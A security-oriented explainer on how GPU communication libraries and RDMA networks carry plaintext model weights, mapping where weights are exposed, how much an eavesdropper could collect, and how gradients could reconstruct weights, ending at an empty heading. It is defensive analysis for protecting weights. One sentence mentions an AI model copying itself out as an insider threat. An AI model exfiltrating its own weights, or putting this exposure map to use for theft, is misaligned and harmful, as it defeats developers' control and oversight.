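# Collective communication libraries and RDMA networking as handlers of plaintext model weights

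## How model weights move between GPUs

Collective communication libraries are software packages that exchange data among processors working on the same task. In artificial intelligence, these are mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and a large model may run on thousands of them at once. Three common libraries are NVIDIA's NCCL, AMD's RCCL, and Gloo, which began at Facebook (now Meta). Data often travels between machines by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network adapter reads or writes another machine's memory without that machine's processor copying the data. Some of this data is the model's weights, which are normally unencrypted, so a fault or an intruder anywhere along the route can expose them.

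### Weights, shards and plaintext

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The model multiplies its input by them, layer after layer, to produce its output. They are also the expensive part of a model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids that cost, but still needs the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

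The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each fills two terabytes, and a GPU with 200 gigabytes of memory can hold a tenth of that. Engineers therefore split the weights and give each GPU one part, called a shard. Splitting creates traffic between GPUs, because each one regularly has to use data stored in another GPU's memory or combine its results with those of other GPUs.

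The shards are in plaintext (unencrypted) while the GPUs compute on them, because a GPU's circuits can't use encrypted weights until something decrypts them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) accept this as unavoidable in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI companies against hostile states, and ask for tamper protection wherever plaintext exists. Weights can be encrypted while they travel between chips, however, and the draft calls for hardware encryption on the links between accelerators (GPUs and similar chips).

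### The links, from near to far

NVLink is NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, inside one server or, in newer systems, across a rack. AMD's counterpart is xGMI. PCIe, the general-purpose bus inside a server, connects the GPU to the host processor and to the network adapter, a card with its own processor and firmware (the software built into a device). Traffic between machines runs over InfiniBand, a dedicated network with its own adapters and switches, or over RoCE, which carries RDMA on Ethernet.

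The distance between two GPUs only roughly indicates which link they use. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by researchers at ETH Zürich, NVIDIA and Broadcom, found that NCCL sometimes connects two GPUs in the same server through two network adapters to avoid a slow path between the server's processors.

In a socket transfer, the older alternative to RDMA, the sender copies data from the GPU into a buffer in the host's main memory and asks the operating system to transmit it. The receiving machine puts the data into its own main memory and then copies it to its GPU. Plaintext weights sent this way are briefly in the main memory of both machines, where anyone with full administrator rights can read them.

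With RDMA, the adapter reads data from memory and writes it directly into memory on the other machine. The operating system helps set up the connection but takes no part in individual transfers, which is known as kernel bypass. The memory involved may still be the host's rather than the GPU's. GPUDirect RDMA avoids this step through host memory. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* defines it as a direct path over PCIe between a GPU and another company's device. According to Hu and colleagues, NCCL uses this path only where the GPU and the adapter share a PCIe switch, and otherwise uses a buffer in host memory. The same job can therefore leave plaintext in different places on two servers with different wiring.

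GPUDirect RDMA keeps the weights out of host memory in transit, but this security benefit comes with a new exposure because the adapter can access the GPU's memory directly. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* describes this as direct read and write access. NVIDIA also names storage adapters and video capture devices as able to use such a path, so an inventory should cover any that share a server with the weights.

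### What the GPUs exchange

A point-to-point transfer has one sender and one receiver, while a collective operation involves a group of GPUs. AMD's *Collective Operations* defines the standard collective operations exactly. Suppose there are four GPUs, numbered 0 to 3. GPU 0 holds the list (1, 2, 3, 4), GPU 1 has (10, 20, 30, 40), GPU 2 has (100, 200, 300, 400) and GPU 3 has (1000, 2000, 3000, 4000).

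| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Point-to-point, from 0 to 1 | GPU 1 receives (1, 2, 3, 4) |
| Broadcast from GPU 0 | Every GPU has (1, 2, 3, 4) |
| All-gather | Every GPU has all four lists, joined in order |
| Reduce-scatter, with addition | GPU 0 has 1111, GPU 1 has 2222, GPU 2 has 3333, GPU 3 has 4444 |
| All-reduce, with addition | Every GPU has (1111, 2222, 3333, 4444) |

An all-gather performed on the result of the reduce-scatter yields the last row. That is a general rule: reduce-scatter followed by all-gather equals all-reduce.

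Collective operations differ a good deal in how much of a model's weights they expose. If four GPUs each hold one shard of the weights, an all-gather leaves every GPU with all four shards, so an attacker who controls one GPU can obtain them all. In the ring method that Hu and colleagues describe, each GPU passes blocks to its right-hand neighbour, and four GPUs finish in three steps. Each link in the ring carries three of the four shards, or k − 1 of k shards with k GPUs. Splitting a model across machines therefore does very little, by itself, to keep an eavesdropper from collecting it.

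### The libraries

NCCL, which runs on NVIDIA GPUs, provides the four collective operations above, a reduce operation whose result goes to one GPU, and point-to-point sending and receiving. It can use NVLink, PCIe, InfiniBand, RoCE or ordinary sockets. The code is open source, but Hu and colleagues think its internal workings are not documented well enough, which matters to anyone who has to audit it.

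RCCL does the same job for AMD GPUs. AMD's *What is RCCL?* lists the connections RCCL supports: PCIe and xGMI between GPUs, and InfiniBand Verbs (a programming interface for RDMA) or TCP/IP sockets over the network. RCCL's functions have the same names as NCCL's, such as ncclAllReduce for the all-reduce call. Searching a program's source code for "nccl" therefore does not reveal which company's library moves the weights.

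Gloo, the most general of the three, works on data in both ordinary system memory and NVIDIA GPU memory, though people mostly use it for data in system memory. PyTorch is a widely used AI programming framework. Its manual page *Distributed communication package* (2017, last updated June 2026) recommends NCCL for NVIDIA GPUs and Gloo for CPUs, with Gloo as a slower fallback if NCCL causes trouble. PyTorch's Linux builds include Gloo by default, and also include NCCL if they support NVIDIA GPUs.

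PyTorch's manual is inconsistent about which library a job uses when the programmer doesn't choose one. According to one passage, the framework creates both Gloo and NCCL, with Gloo handling data in CPU memory and NCCL handling data in GPU memory. According to another, it picks one to suit the hardware it detects. The manual also lists NCCL as the only option that supports InfiniBand and GPUDirect for RDMA, but Gloo's documentation lists support for both. Inspecting the running job is safer than relying on either source. A job may also use a different library, since PyTorch's *torchcomms* announced NCCLX, which is built to scale past 100,000 GPUs.

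### Who has to be trusted

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could expose the weights. A component is "trusted" in this sense if the owner has no remaining protection when it fails or turns out to be hostile.

The GPU, a buffer in host memory, and an adapter that sends unencrypted data all hold plaintext weights. An attacker who exploits a flaw to read their memory can read the weights.

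Other components never handle weights but can grant access to them. One is the subnet manager, the software that assigns addresses, routes and partitions in an InfiniBand network. It determines which machines may communicate, and each ordinary data packet carries a 16-bit partition key that adapters and switches check before delivery. An attacker who takes over the subnet manager can place a hostile machine in the same partition as a training job, which is a step towards the weights but does not by itself let the attacker read them. According to NVIDIA's security guide for InfiniBand, partition keys are access tokens and have no role in encryption, so a person who taps the cable can ignore them and read the packets' contents.

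A third role is to carry only encrypted data, without holding the key. A switch in this role can delay or lose packets, and its operator can see how much data moves and when, but its failure does not reveal the weights. The switch is therefore outside the trusted computing base for confidentiality.

A component's role can change with its configuration. A switch that carries ciphertext when encryption is on holds plaintext when it is off. Switches that use NVIDIA's SHARP feature must handle plaintext, because they do part of the adding in a reduction and have to read the numbers to add them. The host's operating system can fill two roles at once. It holds plaintext when transfers go through main memory, and it grants access when it loads the driver module that opens GPU memory to the adapter.

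### The adversaries

The attacker with the least initial access is another user of the cluster, who has machines on the same network but no rights over the victim's. Cloud operators cannot assume such users are harmless. NVIDIA provides two settings to restrict customers who have full administrator rights on a rented server. One makes the network adapter's firmware block the server from sending network-management packets, and the other stops the customer from undoing the first.

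An intruder with administrator rights on a host that runs the model is much better placed, because they can read main memory, load drivers and replace the communication library. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect the model even from such an intruder.

Someone with access to cables or switches doesn't need an account on any machine to intercept weights. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes eavesdropping and wiretaps. A firmware supplier, or a spy inside one, has code in the adapter, switch or GPU before the owner turns it on. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other safeguard.

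A disloyal employee's job determines which of these positions they start from. A system administrator starts as the intruder on the host, and a data-centre technician starts as the person at the cables. The draft standard also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider.

The protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five grades, each with a security level (SL). The levels are cumulative.

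| Level | Attacker it should stop | A measure relevant to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Best-effort encryption of stored weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | No weights over public or unencrypted channels |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | As little outside code as possible with access to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level groups | Confidential computing, when available |
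| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

Confidential computing means running work in hardware-protected memory that the machine's owner and host software cannot read, with proof of what is running. Taken literally, the SL2 measure already rules out sending plaintext weights over a cluster's own cables, even though SL2 is meant for defending against opportunistic attackers. The SL3 measure applies to the communication libraries, which have access to the weights and are third-party code in nearly every organisation that uses them.

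The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts and reflect informed judgement more than measurement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's best operation.

States still belong in the threat model because they have both motive and means. A model that can speed up AI research is worth a great deal to a rival government. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount SL4-grade operations more than 100 times a year, and that eight of its 38 attack routes are probably open only to states. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 adversary as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and the group behind the draft standard is aiming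 for 2028 or 2029. Weaker attackers may become more capable in the meantime, since Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to strengthen them increasingly.

According to RAND, defenders do have one advantage, because terabytes of data are hard to steal unnoticed. This advantage applies where data leaves the building but barely applies inside the cluster, where the network is built to move terabytes quickly. A 400-gigabit-per-second link transfers a two-terabyte model in 40 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues therefore place their hardware limit on data rates at the boundary of the area that holds the weights, and require encryption for the links between accelerators inside it.

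## Finding the traffic that carries weights

A training cluster sends several kinds of data at once, and only some of it is weights. Activations are the intermediate results a model computes as text passes through its layers. Gradients indicate how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors, and a rule called the optimizer turns them into new weights. Each weight has one gradient value, so a full set of gradients is as large as the model at equal precision. The size of the activations depends on how much text the GPUs are processing. Which of these cross the network depends on the type of parallelism, meaning how engineers have divided the work among the GPUs.

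### Traffic by type of parallelism

In plain data parallelism, every GPU has a complete copy of the model and processes different text. The GPUs combine their gradients in an all-reduce, and each applies the same update to its own copy. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model with 128 million parameters on eight GPUs, which all-reduce 256 MB of gradients once per update.

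Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, whose weights stay on that GPU. The GPU sends its activations to the GPU that holds the next layers and later receives the gradients of those activations. In the example by Avesani and colleagues, about 50 MB crosses each boundary between GPUs in each direction per batch.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across several GPUs, which compute the layer jointly. They typically need two all-reduces per layer on the forward pass and two on the backward pass, all on activations or their gradients. Because these exchanges are so frequent, engineers usually keep a tensor-parallel group within one server.

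In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many sub-networks ("experts"), and a router picks a few of them for each token. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different GPUs. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes two all-to-all exchanges, in which every GPU sends different data to every other. The first takes the tokens to their experts, and the second brings the results back. Each token is sent as a list of activations, and the experts' weights stay on their GPUs.

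Fully sharded data parallelism sends weights over the network because each GPU stores only one shard and must fetch the rest. The best-known version is ZeRO. *FCDP* (2026), a paper on reducing this traffic, describes ZeRO's three stages. ZeRO-1 divides the optimizer's data among the GPUs, ZeRO-2 also divides the gradients, and ZeRO-3 divides the weights as well. Under ZeRO-3, the GPUs all-gather a layer's weights before its forward computation and again before its backward computation, then reduce-scatter the gradients.

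ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-2 also send weights, though less often. Each GPU has a full copy of the weights but updates only its own portion, so the GPUs must then all-gather the updated portions. A job that its operators just call data parallel may therefore send the entire model over the network at every update.

| Method | What each GPU stores | What the GPUs exchange | Do weights travel during training? |
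|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | The whole model | Gradients | No |
| ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-2 | The whole model | Gradients, then updated weights | Yes, once per update |
| Fully sharded (ZeRO-3) | One shard | Weights and gradients | Yes, at least twice per update |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Activations and their gradients | No |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every layer | Activations and their gradients | No |
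| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens, as activations | No |

Large jobs combine several of these methods. According to Avesani and colleagues, combining them creates no new traffic pattern, so an auditor can examine each method separately. Traffic volume is a poor guide to where the weights are. For a mixture-of-experts model with two trillion parameters, *UB-Mesh* (2025), a Huawei network design, attributes about 97% of the traffic to tensor parallelism and sequence parallelism (which divides long texts among processors). At two bytes per parameter, that model is 4 TB, and a complete copy could fit within the remaining few percent.

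### Classifying the traffic of a running job

The job's configuration shows what traffic to expect, and measurements can check that expectation. NCCL Inspector, a profiler that NVIDIA ships with NCCL 2.28, records the type and size of each collective operation and the number of GPUs and servers that take part. *NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis tool built on these records. It classifies a group's traffic as NVLink traffic if all the group's GPUs are in one server, as adapter traffic if the group has exactly one GPU per server, and as mixed otherwise. The profiling slowed training by less than 2%.

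They tried it on a training run of Nemotron-4, an NVIDIA language model with 340 billion parameters, on 2,048 GPUs. Reduce-scatters made up 58.5% of the bytes and all-gathers 41.2%, and 70.4% of the bytes went through adapters. Only some of the all-gathers carried weights, and identifying them requires knowing which GPUs were in each group. Some ran among the eight GPUs of one server, which formed a tensor-parallel group, so they carried activations. Others ran in data-parallel groups of 32 GPUs, each in a different server, and carried updated weights.

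The Nemotron-4 job also shows how pipeline parallelism limits how much of the model one server handles. The job had eight pipeline stages, and each server's eight GPUs held one stage, or about 85 GB of a 680 GB model. All-gathers brought each server only the weights of its own stage, so someone tapping one server's traffic would have collected an eighth of the model.

Jia and colleagues infer which link traffic uses from where the GPUs are, so they misclassify any traffic within a server that NCCL routes through the network adapters. The profiler also only takes samples, and because it covers only NCCL's operations, it misses storage traffic and any transfer by another RDMA library.

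Network flow records, which list how much each machine sent to each other machine, can help narrow down which traffic carries weights. *LLMPrism* (2025) used one minute of these records to tell data-parallel pairs from pipeline-parallel pairs in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, and made no errors. An intruder who obtains flow records can therefore work out which links are worth tapping, although this method does not separate weights from gradients.

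### Start-up, checkpoints and recovery

Weights also travel outside the regular cycle of computation. At start-up, each machine may read its own shards from storage, or one machine may read the model and broadcast it to the others. PyTorch's standard data-parallel wrapper broadcasts the first process's weights so that all copies of the model start out the same. In a new training run these weights are random numbers, which are useless to a thief, but in a resumed run or a fine-tuning job they are the trained model. Inference services load the weights again whenever an operator adds another copy of the model.

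Some services fetch weights all the time. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) describes ByteDance's recommendation, search and advertising systems, which keep model parameters on dedicated servers. The machines that answer user requests fetch the parameters they need, and training machines push updates back. ByteDance runs these exchanges over RDMA, so in this design ordinary user requests cause weights to cross the RDMA network.

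A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run's state. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, so a full checkpoint is three times the size of the weights (*Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems*, 2025). Not every checkpoint goes to storage. Gemini, a research system unrelated to Google's model, uses GPUDirect RDMA to copy checkpoints into the main memory of other machines in the cluster (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, *Checkmate*, 2025). Those machines then hold plaintext weights that they may not need for their own work.

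Recovery from failure is frequent enough to count as regular traffic. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite 419 failures in Meta's training of Llama 3. After a failure, the checkpointing system in *TierCheck* (2026) fetches the lost state from surviving machines where it can, and from a slower storage tier otherwise. A replacement machine therefore receives plaintext weights soon after it joins, so an attacker who can pass off a machine as a replacement can get the weights without breaking anything else.

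### New weights during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has made weight transfer constant. Inference machines generate answers with the current model, training machines use the scored answers to update it, and the new weights then have to reach the inference machines. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) reports a production job at Meta in which these transfers left GPUs idle for up to 27% of the run time.

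Their largest test used Kimi-K2, a model with 1.03 trillion parameters and 2.05 TB of weights, on 32 training servers and 32 inference servers. Each server had 400 GB/s of network capacity. The shortest possible transfer time is the larger of two quotients:

- M / B_T, the size of the model divided by the training servers' combined sending speed
- M_v / B_v, the weights that one inference server needs divided by its receiving speed

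The first is 0.16 seconds. Four inference servers share each copy of the model, so each server needs a little over 0.5 TB, and the second is about 1.3 seconds. WeightBridge took 2.12 times the theoretical minimum, or under three seconds. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.2 seconds to transfer the same model from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs, compared with 10 to 100 seconds for earlier systems. Its method converts the weights to one byte each during the transfer, which halves the volume.

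The route the weights take determines who can collect them. In the older method, which the open-source framework Miles still uses by default, the training GPUs gather the whole model on one GPU, which broadcasts it to every inference GPU. The full model therefore passes through that GPU's server and every receiving server. With WeightBridge, the 32 training servers jointly send exactly one copy, so each sends about 64 GB, a thirty-second of the model. The inference servers then exchange pieces among themselves, and each still receives about a quarter of the model, so an eavesdropper would collect more from one inference server than from one training server.

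In Licker and colleagues' system, each training GPU writes directly into the memory of the inference GPUs, without involving software on the receiving machines. Before sending, the training GPUs rebuild each full block of weights from its shards, so the training network also carries the weights. Rebuilding took 518 of the 1,233 milliseconds on the profiled GPU. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar direct route that uses NCCL and GPUDirect RDMA to deliver a full set of weights to each copy of the model after every second update.

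Other systems put plaintext weights in host memory. *Laminar* (2025) passes new weights through the main memory of relay processes, so that inference machines can fetch them when they are ready. It does not use a storage system for this because preparing one 4 GB shard took about 8 seconds and sending it over an ordinary network took another 10 to 20. WeightBridge can also hold weights in host memory at either end, so that computation can continue during the transfer. This was slower on the test cluster, where, with a 30-billion-parameter model, the average GPU lost 609 milliseconds per transfer with host memory at both ends and 138 without it. Where the network is fast enough, an operator can reduce exposure by keeping weights out of host memory, without giving up speed.

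Some of these transfers leave the training cluster. *TensorHub* (2026) includes tests with inference machines in another data centre and on spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice. Such jobs routinely send the full model out of the building, so a very large outgoing transfer is no longer a clear sign of theft.

Weight transfers are also getting smaller. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) sends only the weights that changed since the last transfer, without loss of precision. This cuts the volume by a factor of 32 to 54, or up to about 100 with compression. At a factor of 100, a 2 TB transfer would shrink to roughly 20 GB, which is much harder to detect with a volume alarm. An eavesdropper would need an earlier version of the model to make full use of the changed weights.

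### What one observer collects

When a 2 TB model with 1 trillion parameters is fully sharded over 128 GPUs in 16 servers, each GPU stores 15.6 GB. A flat ring all-gather connects all 128 GPUs in a single ring, so each GPU sends the next one 127/128 of the model, or 1.98 TB.

NCCL runs several such rings in parallel, each carrying part of the data, and the rings can leave the server through different adapters. If eight adapters share the load evenly, each sends 248 GB, which takes about 5 seconds at 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s). An update needs one all-gather for the forward pass, another for the backward pass, and a reduce-scatter of the gradients, so each server sends nearly 6 TB per update. The GPUs gather one layer at a time and discard it after use, so no GPU holds the whole model at once, but an eavesdropper with enough storage can keep everything it captures.

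Someone who taps one adapter gets an eighth of the model. Listening longer doesn't help much, because training repeats identical transfers over thousands of iterations, as Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues point out in *MCCL* (2026). As long as the library keeps its routes, the eavesdropper sees newer versions of the same eighth. Someone who taps all the adapters of one server gets the whole model in a single pass, because the incoming traffic includes the one shard missing from the outgoing traffic.

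How much of the model a switch carries depends on the cabling. If all eight adapters of a server connect to the same switch, that switch carries the whole model. Many AI clusters use a rail-optimised layout, in which the first adapter of every server connects to one switch, the second adapter to another, and so on. Each of these switches carries an eighth of the model if every ring stays on its own rail.

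A hierarchical all-gather reduces the data each server sends over the network by only about 5% compared with the flat ring. GPUs in the same position in each server first exchange shards over the network, in eight groups of 16, and the GPUs within each server then share the results over NVLink. Each adapter sends 15/128 of the model, or 234 GB, for a total of 1.88 TB per server. No routing scheme can improve on this by much, because each server starts with a sixteenth of the model and has to bring in the other fifteen sixteenths.

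Changing where the shards are stored has a much larger effect. In hybrid sharding, each group of closely connected GPUs splits a complete copy of the model among its members, and only gradients travel between groups. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report on models trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, describes this arrangement for SuperPoDs, which are large groups of chips with fast internal links. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) uses the same two tiers for speed, because bandwidth between groups is about a tenth of the bandwidth within them.

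The example model is too large to shard within one server, since each of the eight GPUs would need 250 GB for the weights alone. Sharding it within each of two 64-GPU groups would reduce that to 31 GB per GPU. If fast internal links connect the GPUs in each group, the links between the groups carry no weights during training, and a server's adapters send about 250 GB of gradients per update instead of nearly 6 TB of mixed traffic. The weights still travel over the internal links, which in a SuperPoD extend well beyond one server, so those links belong in the inventory.

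### What gradients reveal

Keeping weights off a link is not enough if gradients cross it. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient g by a learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights:

w ← w − η·g

Anyone who has the old weights, the gradient and the learning rate can do the same subtraction, and then repeat it for the next update. Adam is more complicated but has the same property. Leaving out a small correction for the early steps, its rule is:

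m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²
w ← w − η·m / (√v + ε)

Here m and v are the two running averages, which start at zero, and β₁, β₂ and ε are fixed settings. Apart from the weights, everything in the rule comes from the gradients or the configuration file.

Bhardwaj and colleagues built a working system on this principle to make checkpoints without interrupting training. A network switch copies the combined gradients to a few ordinary servers without GPUs, which start from the same model and run the same optimizer. When the researchers compared weights and optimizer data after each iteration, the servers' copies matched those from the training run to the eighth decimal place. One such server could keep up with the training of a 6.7-billion-parameter model. An attacker who controlled the switch would be in much the same position to maintain a copy of the weights.

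The attacker would have a harder job than the switch in *Checkmate*, where the training machines mark the gradients to be copied. An eavesdropper would have to find the gradients without marks, though NCCL's fixed ordering of transfers would help. *Checkmate* also reports correctness results for a 60-million-parameter image model over 500 iterations, which is far smaller than a frontier training run.

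To copy the whole model, an eavesdropper also needs all of the gradients, which large jobs spread over many groups of GPUs. For Llama 3's largest version, Bhardwaj and colleagues count 128 data-parallel groups and 256 streams to copy. A partial tap is still useful because Adam updates each weight independently, so the gradients for an eighth of the model are enough to follow that eighth. However, many jobs scale down all gradients when their combined size is too large, and the eavesdropper would then also need the scaling factor. A missed update leaves an error in the copy, which makes it useless as a checkpoint because a checkpoint must be exact. A thief may accept a model that is slightly off, but Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test how quickly missed updates degrade it.

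Someone who starts listening mid-run needs the weights from that moment to reconstruct later weights from the gradients, and also needs Adam's running averages to make an exact copy. The weights at the start of a run can be easy to get. A fine-tuning job may begin from a model that anyone can download, and a new run begins from random numbers that the right software and seed can reproduce. Without a starting point, the gradients mainly show how far the weights have moved.

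Finally, the combined gradient has to cross the link. In a ring reduce-scatter it does not, because the GPU that owns a portion adds its own contribution last and keeps the result, as Hu and colleagues show. This gives fully sharded jobs little protection, since they send the weights themselves. In a ring all-reduce, the finished gradients do circulate. Hybrid sharding uses an all-reduce between its groups, over links that no longer carry weights. If an operator leaves those links unencrypted for that reason, an eavesdropper with an earlier checkpoint could follow the model's later versions.

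## Following a shard from one GPU to another

An operator who knows which transfers carry weights can then look for every component that holds those weights on the way. Hu and colleagues give the most detailed published account of a transfer, based on NCCL 2.19.1. NCCL has since passed version 2.31, and some of the changes affected where plaintext is held.

### Setting up the connection

A training job usually runs one process per GPU. Each process passes NCCL the same identifier, and NCCL joins them into a communicator, the group of GPUs that will exchange data. The processes send these setup messages, which contain no weights, over ordinary TCP sockets.

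NCCL then reads the server's wiring from /sys, the directory where Linux describes its devices, to work out which adapter each GPU should use and which transfers can bypass host memory. AMD's *Environment Variables*, which documents the settings of both NCCL and RCCL, describes a topology file that NCCL loads before it reads /sys. Anyone who can edit that file can influence whether weights pass through host memory.

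Next, NCCL splits the work into channels, each of which handles its own part of the data on its own section of the GPU. For large transfers, a channel has a 4 MiB buffer divided into eight 512 KiB slots.

The adapter can't use this buffer until NCCL registers it. Registration gives the adapter the buffer's addresses and produces a remote key, which a remote machine must present to use the memory. Registering GPU memory takes extra software, and NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* describes two options. One is nvidia-peermem, a kernel module that comes with the GPU driver, which an administrator has to load after every restart. The other is dma-buf, a Linux mechanism for sharing memory between devices, which needs a recent kernel and NVIDIA's open-source driver. NCCL detects dma-buf automatically and then doesn't use the module. If neither option works, NCCL puts the buffer in host memory.

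Finally, the two ends connect their queue pairs. Each pair of GPUs has two queue pairs, one for the data and one for short messages in the other direction, in which the receiver sends the address and remote key of a free buffer. Remote keys therefore cross the network throughout a job, not just during setup, which matters if the adapter's memory isolation is weak. From version 2.22 on, NCCL by default connects two GPUs only when they first need to exchange data, so an inspection right after start-up can find fewer connections than the job will eventually have.

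### Moving one piece

NCCL sends a shard in pieces of up to 512 KiB, one slot at a time. With GPUDirect RDMA at both ends, each piece takes the same route:

| Step | What happens | Where the plaintext is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sending GPU copies a piece of the shard into a free slot | Twice in the sending GPU's memory |
| 2 | The proxy, a thread on the CPU, sees that the slot is full and gives the adapter a work request | No change, because the request contains only addresses, a length and a key |
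| 3 | The adapter reads the slot over PCIe and cuts the data into packets | Also in the PCIe switch and the adapter |
| 4 | The packets cross the network | Also in the cables and network switches |
| 5 | The receiving adapter checks the key and writes the data over PCIe | Also in the second adapter, its PCIe switch and a slot in the receiving GPU's memory |
| 6 | The receiving GPU copies the piece to its final place and, in a ring, into a slot for the next GPU | Up to three times in the receiving GPU's memory |

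A 15.6 GB shard, the size in the 128-GPU example, takes about 30,000 of these rounds.

The slots hold very little of the model at any moment. If one channel had a 400-gigabit link to itself, it would overwrite its buffer about every 84 microseconds. NCCL reuses the slots in rotation, so unless something clears them, the last pieces of one transfer stay there until the next. An attacker who can read GPU memory doesn't need the slots, because the full shard is in the same memory. The slots matter much more when they are in host memory, where an intruder with administrator rights can collect the weights piece by piece without accessing the GPU.

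Plaintext weights sent between devices over PCIe can also pass through the processor chip. NVIDIA warns that a server's I/O virtualisation, which includes the IOMMU, can redirect all traffic between PCIe devices to the CPU's root complex, the point where the PCIe bus meets the processor. NCCL does not store the redirected weights in host memory. NVIDIA advises turning off the responsible feature, Access Control Services (ACS), on physical servers because it slows transfers or even hangs them, but virtual machines need it to function. Turning ACS off also removes a check on which devices can reach each other.

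### The host CPU still directs the transfer

GPUDirect RDMA takes the CPU out of the data path but not the control path, a distinction that descriptions often omit. The CPU neither copies nor reads the weights in the route above, but in the classic design the proxy still posts a request for every piece, specifying which memory the adapter should read and where the data should go.

An attacker who controls the proxy's process could therefore have the adapter send registered memory somewhere else without the CPU reading any weights. The process belongs in the trusted computing base even when GPUDirect RDMA is working.

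The proxy also accepts input from the network. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.30.7* lists a fix for a fault that let an outside TCP request hang the proxy's service. The fault could stop a job but did not let anyone read weights. Even so, outsiders should not be able to reach a component that directs weight transfers.

### Detours through host memory and other GPUs

NCCL has three protocols for moving data through its buffers, and one of them always uses host memory for traffic between machines. The figures are from Hu and colleagues:

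| Protocol | What it sends at a time | Delay per hop | Share of peak bandwidth | Where plaintext rests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Large chunks | About 6 µs | Nearly all | GPU memory with GPUDirect RDMA, otherwise host memory |
| LL | 4 bytes of data and a 4-byte flag | About 1 µs | 25–50% | Host memory |
| LL128 | 120 bytes of data and an 8-byte flag | About 2 µs | About 95% | GPU memory with GPUDirect RDMA, otherwise host memory |

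LL stands for "low latency". Its flag shows that the data next to it is valid, so the data can be used without waiting for a whole chunk. The CPU must check the flag repeatedly to know when to send. Checking GPU memory over PCIe is much slower than checking host memory, so NCCL puts the buffer in host memory, which rules out GPUDirect RDMA for LL.

LL should expose little of a large model because NCCL uses it for small transfers, and a layer's weights are usually big enough for the Simple protocol. A channel's LL buffer is 256 KiB, half of which holds flags. Small sets of parameters could still be sent with LL. An operator can exclude LL with the NCCL_PROTO setting, but this adds some delay. AMD advises against changing this setting except to turn off a protocol when a bug is suspected, and warns that forcing LL128 on unsuitable hardware can corrupt data.

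The socket transport, which NCCL uses when the network has no RDMA, exposes far more because all its traffic goes through host memory. The shared-memory transport has the same effect within one server because one process writes the data into host memory and the other reads it. NCCL uses this transport when two GPUs can't access each other's memory directly, and sometimes when they can, because direct PCIe traffic between GPUs on different CPU sockets is often slow.

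On servers without NVLink, NCCL by default copies outgoing data into host memory before the adapter reads it, even if GPUDirect RDMA works for incoming data. A cluster of PCIe cards with the right drivers and wiring can therefore have GPUDirect RDMA enabled and still place every outgoing weight briefly in host memory. The NCCL_NET_GDR_READ setting can turn this copy off, though AMD notes that on some platforms reading from GPU memory is slightly slower than reading from host memory.

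Plaintext can also be copied to a GPU that is neither the sender nor the receiver. With a feature called PXN, a GPU passes its data over NVLink to a second GPU in the same server, which sends it on through its own adapter. Point-to-point transfers use PXN by default, even when the first GPU has a good adapter nearby, so that one GPU can combine the whole server's traffic. This makes little difference if all the GPUs in the server already have the same weights. In a pipeline-parallel or expert-parallel job, where they don't, it lets one compromised GPU read what its neighbours send.

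On some newer machines, host memory and GPU memory are not fully separate. *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM)* (2025), an NVIDIA white paper, explains that the CPU in GH200, GB200 and GB300 systems can address GPU memory directly. By default, Linux treats GPU memory as ordinary memory and may use it to cache files. Under Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, every container can then allocate memory on every GPU in the server, including GPUs it has no permission to use. This doesn't necessarily let a container read someone else's weights, but an operator can't assume that only GPU programs use GPU memory on these machines.

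NVIDIA's alternative, CDMM, has NVIDIA's driver manage GPU memory, so ordinary programs must use NVIDIA's CUDA interface to reach it. CDMM is off by default, except in Kubernetes installations that use version 580.65.06 or later of NVIDIA's driver container. An administrator chooses the mode when loading the driver, so CDMM does not protect against an intruder with administrator rights.

### What newer releases changed

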